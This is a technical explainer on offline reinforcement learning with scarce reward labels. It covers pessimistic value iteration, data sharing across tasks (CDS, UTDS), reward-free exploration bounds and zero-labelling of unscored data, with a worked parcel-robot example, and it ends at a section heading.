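# Sharing unlabelled data in offline reinforcement learning, and pessimistic ensembles for learned rewards

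## Learning from recorded data when most rewards are missing

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed collection of recorded experience. In ordinary (online) reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries an action, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour. An offline algorithm can't try actions as it learns, so researchers can't test a guess before relying on it. They use offline learning where experiments are costly or dangerous, and the usual examples are healthcare and autonomous driving.

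Recordings are usually much easier to get than rewards. A robot can log every movement with almost no effort, but a person has to score the movements. A recorded step is called labelled if it has a reward and unlabelled if it doesn't. Some researchers study when unlabelled data can be added to labelled data while keeping the mathematical guarantees on the result. Others study reward models, which are fitted to the few available rewards to predict the missing ones, and how far to lower their predictions where they are uncertain. Much of the work on reward models comes from language model training, where a model fitted to human comparisons supplies the reward.

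Suppose we have a log of 50,000 movements by a robot arm that sorts parcels. A person has watched 500 of them and scored each one from 0 to 1, but the other 49,500 have no score.

### States, actions and value

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) sets it out for several kinds of learning problem. For the robot, the state s is the position of the arm and the parcels, and the action a is a command to the motors. A transition is a step from one state to the next, and the dynamics are the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the possible next states. The reward r(s, a) is the score for taking that action in that state, here between 0 and 1.

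A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they earn, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. The expected total is the value of the policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The optimal policy π⋆ has the highest value from every state, and the suboptimality of a learned policy is the value of π⋆ minus its own value. Offline learning aims to make this suboptimality small using only the recorded data.

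### Why raw averages pick poorly tested actions

The difficulty appears even with one state and one decision, a setting known as a multi-armed bandit. Suppose a robot arm can pick up a parcel with grip A or grip B. It has tried A 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and B twice, with an average of 0.9. A learner that ranks actions by their averages chooses B, despite having only two trials of it. Subtracting a penalty of 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of trials, lowers A's score to about 0.57 and B's to about 0.19, so the learner chooses A.

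| Grip | Trials | Average reward | Penalty 1/√n | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The choice reverses. This is pessimism in the technical sense: acting on a lower estimate of reward or value where data are scarce.

The problem with grip B is systematic rather than bad luck. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) attributes it to "spurious correlation". An action's average reward has zero expected error if the action is fixed in advance, but not if the learner picks the action because its average is high, since the same data then produces both the error and the choice. If every action were truly worth nothing and the rewards were pure noise, the chosen action's estimate would be the largest of many random draws, and it would tend to come from an action with few trials because those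 estimates vary most.

This problem can persist even when most of the data is good. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best action always yields a reward of 1/2, while each of the others yields 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The best action makes up the overwhelming majority of the data. But if another action appears only once and happens to yield 1, its average is 1, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average will choose it over the best one. The paper proves that for every dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a bandit problem in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the data in expectation and this learner still gets almost 0.3 less reward per decision than the best action would give.

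Their repair is a penalty with a statistical meaning. For an action with n trials they subtract

b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2n) )

where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the accepted probability that some average lies further than its penalty from the truth. With two grips and δ = 0.05 the scores become about 0.55 for A and −0.15 for B, so the plain 1/√n was, if anything, gentle on B.

In a task with many steps, errors compound because the estimated value of each state depends on the estimated value of the next. This happens alongside distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was fitted on and the cases it is used on. The log reflects the behaviour of whatever controlled the arm during recording. A better policy will steer the arm into states that are rare in the log, where the estimates are worst.

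### Coverage of every policy, or only of the best one

Coverage measures how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. For each state-action pair, Rashidinejad and colleagues divide the share of time that policy π spends on the pair by the pair's share of the dataset, and they define C^π as the largest of these ratios. If the policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 2% of the dataset, C^π is at least 5. C⋆ is the value for the optimal policy, and C⋆ = 1 means that the dataset matches what an expert following that policy would produce.

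Older theoretical results mostly required a bound on this ratio for all policies at once. For the robot, that would mean having recordings of every mistake an arm can make, such as throwing parcels off the belt. Coverage of the optimal policy is a much weaker requirement, because the log only has to include what the arm would do under that policy, whatever else it contains.

Pessimism needs only the weaker kind, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Write r(a) for the true mean reward of an action and r̂(a) for its recorded average, and suppose the penalties are large enough that every average lies within b(a) of the truth. A penalised score r̂(a) − b(a) can then never exceed r(a), nor fall more than 2b(a) below it. Let â be the action with the highest penalised score and a⋆ the best action. Then

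r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a⋆) − b(a⋆) ≥ r(a⋆) − 2b(a⋆)

The loss is at most twice the penalty on the best action. This bound doesn't depend on the penalties on the other actions, so it makes no difference how rarely bad grips appear in the log. Without subtracting the penalties, the first inequality fails, and a single bad action that looks good by chance is enough to ruin the result.

For MDPs with a finite list of S states, Chi and colleagues report that a pessimistic algorithm comes within ε of the optimal value once the number of recorded transitions reaches roughly

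S·C⋆ / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do with fewer in general. The requirement grows in proportion to C⋆, and coverage of other policies does not enter. Their analysis assumes, for simplicity, that the learner already knows the reward function. That assumption is the one that fails for the parcel robot.

If grip B really is the better one, pessimism will miss it. The bound is uninformative here, because twice the penalty on B is more than 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The method still does nearly as well as any action the data do cover. Pessimism can also fall short on very good data. When the best action makes up more than half of the log, copying the most frequent action has an error that shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single setting of their penalty achieves the best rate both on such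 data and on more mixed data. This drawback is confined to the one-state problem. With two or more states and a single decision in each, their pessimistic method is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the quality of the log.

### From counting to features: the linear MDP

Counting trials works when the same situation recurs. A robot arm almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. The theory gets around this by describing each pair of state and action with a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s, a), and assuming that what matters is linear in those features. In a linear MDP,

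P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ μ(s′)  and  r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ θ

where r is now the expected reward. The learner knows φ. It does not know θ, which fixes the rewards, or μ, which fixes the dynamics. This is a strong assumption, and real robots with cameras do not come with a suitable φ. Its attraction is that learning turns into linear regression, whose uncertainty statisticians can calculate exactly.

The calculation uses a matrix that sums up which directions in feature space the data have explored:

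Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum runs over the recorded steps, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant (1 in the theorems below) that keeps Λ invertible. The uncertainty about a new case with features φ is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

This quantity generalises 1/√n. If every pair of state and action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, then Λ is a diagonal matrix of counts, each increased by λ, and √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) equals 1/√(n + λ). When pairs share features, the uncertainty of a pair also depends on how closely it resembles other pairs in the log. For example, suppose a log contains 100 movements with φ = (1, 0) and 4 with φ = (0, 1). With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of Λ are 101 and 5, so the uncertainty is 0.10 for the first type of movement and 0.45 for the second. A movement with φ = (0.6, 0.8) never appears in the log, but its uncertainty is 0.36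 because it shares features with movements that do. If it had its own feature, its count would be zero and its uncertainty would be 1.0.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues combine these pieces into pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). Each episode has a fixed number of steps H, with no discount factor, and the data are K recorded episodes with all their rewards. The data may come from any mixture of behaviour, even a deliberately unhelpful one, as long as the rewards and next states follow the real process. The algorithm starts at the end of the episode, where the remaining value is zero, and works backwards. At each step h it does the following.

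1. For each recorded transition at step h, add the reward to the estimated value of the state that came next, and fit these sums by a linear regression on φ. The small constant λ regularises the fit. The result predicts the total future reward of any action in any state.
2. Compute the uncertainty penalty Γ(s, a) = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with Λ built from the data at that step.
3. Subtract the penalty from the prediction, and cut the result off at zero below and at the largest total still attainable above.
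4. In each state choose the action with the highest penalised prediction. Record that prediction as the value of the state and move to step h − 1.

The regression for each step uses the penalised value from the next step, so an action that leads to states the log covers poorly gets a lower value estimate, even if the action itself is common in the log.

The guarantee has the same shape as the two-grip argument. Set β = c·d·H·√ζ, where c is a constant and ζ = log(2dHK/ξ). With probability at least 1 − ξ, the learned policy satisfies, from every starting state x,

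suboptimality ≤ 2β · Σₕ E_{π⋆}[ √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) | s₁ = x ]

The loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the *optimal* policy would collect along its own path. If the log covers that path reasonably well, the bound scales as d^{3/2}H²/√K, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves it. Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there are a linear MDP and a dataset on which its expected loss is at least a constant multiple of the same sum, without the factor β. No algorithm can therefore avoid the loss from missing data about the optimal policy's path in every case.

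That leftover factor is large. With d = 10, H = 100 and c = 1, and ignoring the logarithm, β is 1,000, while no episode can earn more than 100. A hundred recordings in a given direction would reduce the penalty only to about 100, and reducing it to 1 would take a million. The theorem is best read as describing which data matter and how fast errors shrink, not as a way to choose β for a real robot.

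The discounted version, which fits the parcel robot better, appears in Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For N recorded transitions and rewards of at most r_max, the bound becomes

suboptimality ≤ (2c·r_max / (1 − γ)²) · √( d³ζ / (C†N) )

with ζ again a logarithmic term. C† is a coverage number that runs the opposite way from C⋆. It is the largest C for which the average of φφᵀ over the data is at least C times its average under the optimal policy, so a higher C† means better data.

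### What unlabelled data can and cannot teach

The regression in PEVI needs the reward and the next state from each transition. An unlabelled transition supplies only the next state, but this still shows what happens when the arm makes a given movement, so all 50,000 recordings help to estimate the dynamics.

Unlabelled recordings alone contain no information about the reward. Suppose two depots have identical robots and identical logs, but one wants parcels sorted by size and the other by destination. The unlabelled data are the same in both, so no amount of them can show which depot the robot is in. Hu and colleagues make this precise for linear MDPs, where uncertainty about the learned reward depends only on the size and quality of the labelled data. With unlimited unlabelled data and adequate coverage, the uncertainty about the dynamics vanishes, but θ must still be estimated from 500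 scores. If the recordings are known to come from a near-optimal operator, however, the operator's choice of movements is evidence of what is wanted. Methods that learn from demonstrations use this evidence, which an arbitrary log doesn't provide.

The obvious way to use the 49,500 unscored movements can make a pessimistic algorithm too confident about rewards. This method fits a reward model to the 500 scores, fills in the missing rewards with its predictions, and runs the algorithm on all the data. Suppose grip B has its two scored trials, averaging 0.9, and also occurs in 5,000 unscored recordings, for which the reward model predicts 0.9 every time. The algorithm now counts 5,002 trials of B, so B's penalty falls from 0.71 to 0.014 and B beats A by 0.89 to 0.57. The small penalty is fair for the dynamics, since 5,002 recordings do show where the parcel goes, but it is far too small for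 the reward, because the evidence is still only two scores.

If the true mean reward of grip B is 0.3, the new policy raises the learned reward from 0.6 to 0.9 while the true reward falls from 0.6 to 0.3. This is over-optimisation, which means raising the learned reward so far that the true reward levels off or falls. It is the same selection effect as in the bandit example, but the error is now in the reward model, so a penalty based on the number of transitions does not correct for it. Hu and colleagues argue that plain reward prediction can do badly because overestimated rewards undermine the pessimism of the algorithm that runs on them. Their method, Provable Data Sharing, therefore subtracts from the learned reward a separate penalty computed only from the labelled data.

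## Sharing data between tasks when the reward can be computed (from 2021)

A computer can score some recordings without anyone watching them. If a depot wants parcels sorted by size, and its log records each parcel's dimensions and the bin it landed in, a short program can compute the reward for every movement. The same program works just as well on the log of a robot arm that was sorting parcels by destination.

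Relabelling uses this to create more training data. It takes a transition (s, a, r_j, s′) from task j, replaces r_j with r_i(s, a), the reward task i gives for the same state and action, and adds (s, a, r_i, s′) to the data for task i. This requires that task i's reward can be computed for any recorded state and action. The tasks must also share the same dynamics, because relabelling leaves the next state s′ unchanged. In simulators the reward is usually a formula. On real robots it is often a classifier trained to recognise success, and the theory below then treats the classifier's output as the true reward.

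In practice, extra data can nearly halve a policy's score even when every transition has its correct reward, which leaves only the dynamics uncertain.

### How sharing everything can hurt

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried the plain strategy on a simulated two-legged walker with three tasks: running forward, running backward and jumping. They trained a policy for each task on its own data, and then on the relabelled data of all three. Their learning algorithm was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method that pushes down the estimated value of actions that the policy favours but the data lack. Across three mixtures of data, sharing raised the score in five of the nine cases. The results for jumping went both ways:

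| Jumping data | Transitions | Score, own data | Score, all data | Divergence, own data | Divergence, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded while training a medium policy | 109,511 | 1,603 | 1,225 | 3.6 | 15.9 |
| A medium policy | 100,000 | 351 | 776 | 5.6 | 21.3 |
| An expert policy | 5,000 | 1,575 | 885 | 3.1 | 27.5 |

The divergence measures distribution shift by comparing the policy learned from the jumping data alone with the behaviour policy, which is how often each action appears in the dataset at each state. In the bottom row, 5,000 transitions of expert jumping were pooled with about 141,000 transitions of weaker running, and the score fell by 44%. But divergence alone doesn't determine the score, which more than doubled in the middle row even though divergence nearly quadrupled there too. The jumping data in that row were mediocre, so the policy had more to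 gain from other recordings.

Yu and colleagues trace the damage to the way many offline algorithms guard against unfamiliar actions. In general form, these algorithms look for the policy π that maximises

J_D(π) − α·D(π, π_β)

where J_D(π) is the policy's expected return in a model built from the dataset, D is its divergence from the behaviour policy π_β, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Adding data changes π_β, so the penalty now ties the policy to different behaviour. The divergence in their analysis is, at each state,

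D(π, π_β) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ( π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose in some state the log has 100 expert recordings, all using grip A, and another task adds 2,500 recordings that all use grip B. For a policy that always picks A, the divergence is 0 before sharing. After sharing, A makes up 1/26 of the data and the divergence is 25. The algorithm can reduce the penalty by moving towards B, even if the relabelled rewards are correctly lower for B.

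### Admitting only promising transitions

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose, conservative data sharing (CDS), optimises the choice of data along with the policy. Ideally it would search through every dataset that relabelling could produce and keep the one that makes the objective above largest. That search is intractable, so they replace it with a test on single transitions. The test uses the conservative value

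Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − α · ( π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 )

which is the ordinary estimated value minus a penalty for actions that the policy favours more than the data do. A relabelled transition enters the data for task i if its conservative value for that task exceeds the expected conservative value of the task's own data. If the parcels already sorted by size have an average conservative value of 40, a movement from the destination log enters at 55 and stays out at 20. The formal version of the rule replaces the average with an adjustable percentile. The code softens the test further, giving each transition a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with its margin over the threshold. Values change as the policy improves, so CDS repeats the selection throughout training.

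The bound behind this is a guarantee of safe improvement. Write π̂ for the learned policy, π_β for the behaviour policy of the task's own data, π_β⋆ for that of the selected data, and n(s) for the number of selected transitions at state s. With high probability,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_β) − (c/(1 − γ)²) · E_s[ √( (D(π̂, π_β⋆)(s) + 1) / n(s) ) ] + α·D(π̂, π_β⋆) + [ J(π_β⋆) − J(π_β) ]

where J is the true expected return and c is a constant. The square root is the sampling error. The α term is a margin by which the learned policy must beat the selected behaviour in the model, or its penalty would not be worth paying. The bracket is the improvement in behaviour that comes from selecting good data, and Yu and colleagues prove that it is not negative if α is large enough, leaving sampling error aside.

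They argue that a higher divergence can raise the sampling error unless the larger number of transitions makes up for it. With this divergence, the extra transitions always do so for a fixed policy at a given state. In the grip example, (D + 1)/n(s) is 1/100 before sharing and 26/2,600, or 1/100, after it. In general, the ratio equals Σₐ π(a|s)²/n(s, a), which extra data can't increase. The danger in sharing everything therefore comes from the bracketed term, which turns negative when many weak recordings make the behaviour policy worse.

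The guarantee also compares the learned policy only with the behaviour that produced the task's own data, so if that behaviour was random, the guaranteed performance is little better than random. It applies to the exact solution of the intractable search, which the threshold rule only approximates.

Yu and colleagues tested CDS in four simulated environments. The "strict rule" below is a simpler variant that includes a transition only if doing so reduces the divergence.

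| Environment | CDS | Strict rule | All data | Own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, average score | 1,014 | 1,022 | 781 | 927 |
| Doors and drawers, success rate | 70.1% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 33.4% |
| Large maze, recordings assigned to goals at random | 22.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Picking and placing with a camera | 74.8% | not run | 66.4% | 60.8% |

The door and drawer tasks give the clearest case for selection. A robot had to open or close a door or a drawer, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Two of the four tasks had 152,000 transitions of mixed quality, and the other two had 2,000 expert transitions. The robot closed the door in 4.0% of attempts when trained only on that task's 2,000 transitions. Sharing all the data raised this to 48.3%, and CDS raised it to 65.3%, although the 95% interval around the last figure is nearly 28 points either way. The weights also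 look sensible, since recordings of closing the door got an average weight of 0.46 for the door-opening task, while recordings of closing the drawer got 0.02.

On the walker, CDS mostly reduces the harm from sharing data. It scored 1,418 on jumping, far above the 885 from sharing everything but below the 1,575 from the expert data alone. Sharing everything did best on running backward (757, against 565 for CDS). The gain in the average comes from running forward, where the score rose from 590 to 1,058. In the camera experiment, with ten tasks and 100,000 recorded episodes, CDS reached 74.8%, against 62.3% for a grouping of tasks that engineers had designed by hand and 71.1% for an older method that sends each transition to the task where it has the highest value. The intervals for CDS and the older method overlap, and each had only three training runs.

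### Keeping everything and penalising uncertain values

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, share the whole dataset instead of selecting from it. They object that CDS can discard most of the shared data (90% if it keeps only the top tenth) and that its selection keeps changing during training, which makes learning unstable. They also think the CDS bound is more relevant to imitation than to finding the best policy, because it measures success against recorded behaviour.

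Uncertainty-based data sharing (UTDS) trains five Q-networks that start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so UTDS uses the standard deviation of the predictions, Γ(s, a), to measure uncertainty.

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the pooled, relabelled data.
2. Train each network towards r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − β₁Γ(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action that the current policy would take next.
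3. At recorded states, sample further actions from the current policy, which the data may not contain, and pull their values down towards Q − β₂Γ.
4. Adjust the policy towards actions for which the lowest of the five predictions is high.

Bai and colleagues set β₁ to only 0.001, while β₂ starts at 3 and shrinks during training. Most of the pessimism therefore probably comes from steps 3 and 4.

For the theory they return to the linear MDP and to the penalty of pessimistic value iteration, β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Every shared transition adds a term φφᵀ to Λ, so the uncertainty at any state and action can fall or stay the same, but never rise. Recall the log with 100 movements of type (1, 0) and 4 of type (0, 1), whose uncertainties were 0.10 and 0.45. If another task contributes 20 movements of the second type, 0.45 drops to 0.20. If it contributes 1,000 of the first type, 0.45 stays where it is. For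 the same multiplier β, and up to a constant factor, this gives

suboptimality ≤ Σₜ E_{π⋆}[ Γ(sₜ, aₜ; own and shared data) ] ≤ Σₜ E_{π⋆}[ Γ(sₜ, aₜ; own data) ]

The expectation is taken over the trajectories of the optimal policy π⋆ for the target task. Shared data tighten the bound to the extent that they cover those trajectories, and data from an irrelevant task leave it unchanged. Unlike the CDS bound, this one measures the gap to the optimal policy and doesn't depend on the quality of the policy that collected the data.

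The proof does not fully apply to the algorithm. It assumes that the actions sampled in step 3 come with their true target values, which can't be computed because the log doesn't show where those actions lead. It also assumes fixed, known features, whereas the networks learn theirs during training. When Bai and colleagues plotted the uncertainty of trained networks, it fell sharply for the shared data but rose slightly for some of the main task's own data, a rise the theorem rules out. Even if the upper bound doesn't rise, the score can still fall.

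All five networks train on the same computed reward, so their disagreement measures uncertainty about the future value of actions that are rare in the data, not uncertainty about the reward. This is the right quantity to measure when the reward is exact. If a model instead predicted the rewards for the unscored recordings of grip B, all five networks would train on the same predictions, so their disagreement would not reveal errors in those predictions. Bai and colleagues mention that one could learn an unknown reward function from the data, but their theorems do not cover the error this would add.

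### The benchmark results

The benchmark has four tasks for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm that reaches for one of four positions. For every task, Bai and colleagues recorded five datasets of 1,000 episodes, ranging from random to expert behaviour. They paired each dataset with the full training record of one other task for the same body at a time, which gives 60 combinations per body. The average scores below are out of 1,000 for the first two bodies and 250 for the arm. They don't include UTDS itself.

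| | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that produced the data | 498 | 515 | 123 |
| CQL, own data | 364 | 437 | 107 |
| CQL, shared data | 419 | 436 | 55 |
| Ensemble of Q-networks, own data | 522 | 562 | 125 |

Sharing all data with CQL helped the walker, whose tasks build on one another, as walking does on standing. It halved the score of the arm, whose tasks conflict. UTDS benefited from the arm's variety of tasks and improved on single-task training in most combinations, while CDS mostly failed to. On the walker and the four-legged robot, UTDS gained most where the main task had random or mediocre data. It gained little on running, the hardest task, probably because recordings of easier tasks show little of how to run well. On the four-legged robot, sharing slightly lowered UTDS's scores when the main task already had expert data or a full training record.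 Bai and colleagues suspect that UTDS learned poor features in the robot's larger state space.

Part of UTDS's lead over CDS comes from the learning algorithm, not from the decision to share everything. CDS ran on top of CQL, which scored below the recorded behaviour on all three bodies before any data was shared. The ensemble method, an earlier single-task version of UTDS, was already ahead by 158 points on the walker. Bai and colleagues also had to write their own version of CDS because the original code was not public. UTDS trained faster, at 6.6 hours per million steps against 15.8, because CDS has to evaluate many candidate transitions before each update.

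The two answers conflict less than they seem to. Selection matters for an algorithm that keeps its policy close to the average behaviour in the data, because every weak recording shifts that average. A penalty based on how often the data cover an action does not depend on the average. There is therefore good reason to filter when already using CQL or a similar method. Anyone with the compute for an ensemble has a better reason to keep everything, at least when the task's own data are poor.

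CDS and UTDS depend equally on shared dynamics. Yu and colleagues list differing dynamics among the cases that CDS can't handle, and Bai and colleagues share data only between tasks for the same body. Suppose the second log came from an arm with a stronger motor. The CDS test uses estimated value, so it could readily accept a lift that the weaker arm can't perform. In UTDS, the stronger arm's transitions would shrink the penalty just as the weaker arm's own transitions do, but they would make the estimates of the weaker arm's dynamics less accurate.

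### Collecting data before anyone knows the reward

CDS and UTDS use data that has already been collected. If engineers can still decide how the robot collects its data, they can ask how many episodes will be enough for any reward specified later. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, answer this for MDPs with finite sets of states S and actions A, episodes of H steps, and dynamics that may differ from step to step. They distinguish reward-agnostic exploration, where the later reward comes from a limited family fixed in advance, from reward-free exploration, where it can be anything.

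The algorithm first explores using an artificial reward of 1/(c + N), where N is the number of visits so far to a state and action at a given step, so rarely visited state-action pairs have higher rewards. It averages the policies from this phase into one exploration policy, runs that policy to record a dataset, and estimates the dynamics. It receives the real reward only after these steps, and then plans offline and pessimistically on the stored data. Since any policy might turn out to be optimal, the exploration has to cover nearly everything that any policy could reach with reasonable probability. Covering a single good policy would be enough if the reward were known from the start.

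Up to constants and logarithms, the number of episodes that brings the final policy within ε of optimal is

- |S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε for a family whose size is polynomial in |S|, |A| and H;
- |S|²|A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε for every possible reward.

The second term comes from building the exploration policy. Ridel and Cohen also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can handle every reward with fewer than about |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes. An earlier algorithm by Ménard and colleagues (2021) achieves that rate without the second term, so the new lower bound implies that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

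The leading term has an extra factor of |S| because the learner must know more of the dynamics when the reward can be anything. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 next states with equal probability, and the log contains 400 trials of it. If the reward is fixed in advance and is 1 in half of those states and 0 in the rest, the learner only needs to estimate the chance of landing in that half, and its estimate is typically off by 0.025. With a family of rewards, more such estimates must be accurate at once, but this adds only the logarithm of the family's size. An arbitrary reward might be 1 in exactly those states that the 400 trials happened to reach more often than expected, which would make the estimate too high by about 0.2. This is the same selection effect as in the example of the two grips, except that the errors are now selected by the choice of reward. After n trials, the error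 for the worst reward grows like √(|S|/n), compared with 1/√n for a fixed reward, so keeping it equally small takes about |S| times as many trials.

The lower bound uses the same situation. Ridel and Cohen adapt an older construction in which a tree of known transitions leads to many states, whose actions send the learner to a large set of end states with nearly equal probability. The learner must learn the small differences in probability separately for each state the tree leads to, which accounts for |S|². Letting these differences change from step to step adds another factor of H.

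Knowing a limited family of rewards reduces the number of episodes needed only at high accuracy. Consider an example with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.01, the limited family needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ episodes, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ at the optimal rate for every reward, a reduction by a factor of nine. The leading term exceeds the number of episodes needed to build the exploration policy only when ε falls below 1/(|S|H), here 0.001. This threshold is still a large improvement on that of the previous best algorithm for limited families, about 10⁻¹¹ in this example. When ε is above 1/H, here 0.1, the bound of Ménard and colleagues for every reward is smaller, and restricting the family brings no advantage.

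## Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero (2022)

CDS and UTDS need a program or classifier that can score any recorded movement. If only a person can judge the robot's work, the 49,500 unscored recordings still lack rewards. A crude remedy is to give each one the lowest reward the task allows, which can be made zero by shifting the reward scale. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls this unlabelled data sharing (UDS) and reports that it often beats fitting a reward model to the labelled data.

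UDS pools the labelled transitions with the zero-labelled ones and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on all of them. The zero is wrong for any unscored movement that deserved a reward, but the transition still records what happened next. Suppose a scored recording shows the arm dropping a parcel into the right bin for a reward of 1, and an unscored one shows it carrying a parcel to just above that bin. The algorithm values the carrying movement at zero plus γ times the value of the position above the bin, so it learns the route from the unscored recording. In tasks that reward only the final success, zero is also the true reward for most of the route.

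### The three terms of the guarantee

Write f(s, a) for the labelled share, the fraction of recordings of a state and action that carry a score. After averaging in the zeros, the algorithm sees a reward of f·r instead of r, which is too low by (1 − f)·r. Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends on the pair, π̂ the learned policy and π_β the behaviour policy of the pooled data. Yu and colleagues prove that with high probability

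J(π̂) ≥ J(π_β) − reward bias − sampling error + (α/(1 − γ))·D(π̂, π_β)

where

reward bias = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ (d^{π_β}(s, a) − d^π̂(s, a)) · (1 − f(s, a)) · r(s, a)

Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero makes both the learned policy and the recorded behaviour look worse than they are. The reward bias compares these two underestimates. If the recorded behaviour is underestimated by more, the learned policy can look like an improvement over it when it is actually worse.

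The sampling error has nearly the same form as in the CDS bound, but n(s), the number of recordings at a state, now includes both labelled and unlabelled recordings. The last term, the policy improvement, is the same margin over the recorded behaviour as in the CDS bound.

The proof also includes an error term for noise in the recorded rewards, which the theorem's statement omits. This term scales as f/√n_L, where n_L is the number of labelled recordings of the pair. The zeros shrink the reward by the same factor f, so the noise relative to the reward still scales as 1/√n_L, as it would without the unlabelled data. Adding zero-labelled data therefore reduces uncertainty only about the dynamics.

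### Equal and unequal labelled shares

The first favourable case is a log in which someone has scored a random sample of the recordings, so that labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution. Suppose the robot can work at either of two belts. It earns 0.8 per step at the left belt and 0.5 at the right one, and γ = 0.99. If 10% of the recordings of every state and action have scores, the zeros multiply every average reward by 0.1. Every policy's value shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the labelled share differs between the belts, the ranking can change:

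| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 80 | 50 |
| Learned value, 10% labelled at both belts | 8 | 5 |
| Learned value, 5% labelled at left and 20% at right | 4 | 10 |

The theorem's terms account for both outcomes. Suppose the log is split evenly between time on the two belts, so the recorded behaviour is worth 65, and ignore sampling error. With equal shares, the algorithm chooses the left belt. The reward bias is −13.5 and the improvement in the model is 8 − 6.5 = 1.5, which gives 65 + 13.5 + 1.5 = 80. With unequal shares, it chooses the right belt. The bias is 18 and the improvement in the model is 10 − 7 = 3, which gives 65 − 18 + 3 = 50, so the new policy is 15 worse than the recorded behaviour even though it is 3 better in the model.

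Such unequal shares are normal when people choose what to score. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) uses UDS as the learning rule in a study where a labelling budget covers only some of the states. The labelled share is then 1 at the chosen states and 0 elsewhere, and the quality of the learned policy depends on which states are chosen.

Zero rewards cause two complications even when labelled and unlabelled transitions have the same distribution. First, the zeros shrink the learned value but not the divergence penalty. The gap between the belts falls from 30 to 3, so a conservative algorithm's penalty becomes ten times as large relative to that gap unless someone lowers α. Second, the shrinkage depends on how training batches are sampled. In their single-task experiments, Yu and colleagues drew equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions for each batch,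 which shrinks rewards by about half even if only 1% of the data has labels.

Random scoring also gives each movement the same share of scored recordings only on average. If each movement has 100 recordings and a person scores 10% of all recordings at random, one movement could easily get 7 scores and another 13. If the first is worth 0.6 and the second 0.5, their learned rewards are 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042 and 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.065, so the worse movement ranks higher. This error becomes less likely as the number of recordings per movement grows.

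### Poor recordings and long tasks

The second favourable case is when the unlabelled recordings mostly show failures. Their true rewards are close to zero, so the labels are nearly right and the data still reduce the sampling error. Yu and colleagues also expect a benefit when the unlabelled data are plentiful and very good. The labels are then badly wrong, but the good recordings raise J(π_β), the baseline of the guarantee. A conservative algorithm stays close to behaviour that is common in its data, so it partly copies the good behaviour regardless of the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies learning from wrong rewards more generally.

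The third case is a long task with far more unlabelled than labelled data. The sampling error grows like H²/√n, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task and n is the number of recordings at each state. The reward bias grows only like H, so for long tasks, accepting some bias to get a larger n can reduce the total error. If the unlabelled data multiply n by about H², the sampling error also grows only like H.

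This argument compares growth rates, which reveal little about actual sizes. With γ = 0.99, H is 100 and H² is 10,000, but the parcel robot's unscored recordings multiply its data by only 100. That would still cut the sampling error by a factor of ten if the divergence stayed the same. However, the reward bias can be as large as 100, the whole range of possible values, and the guarantee would then be uninformative.

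### Why zeros can beat a reward model

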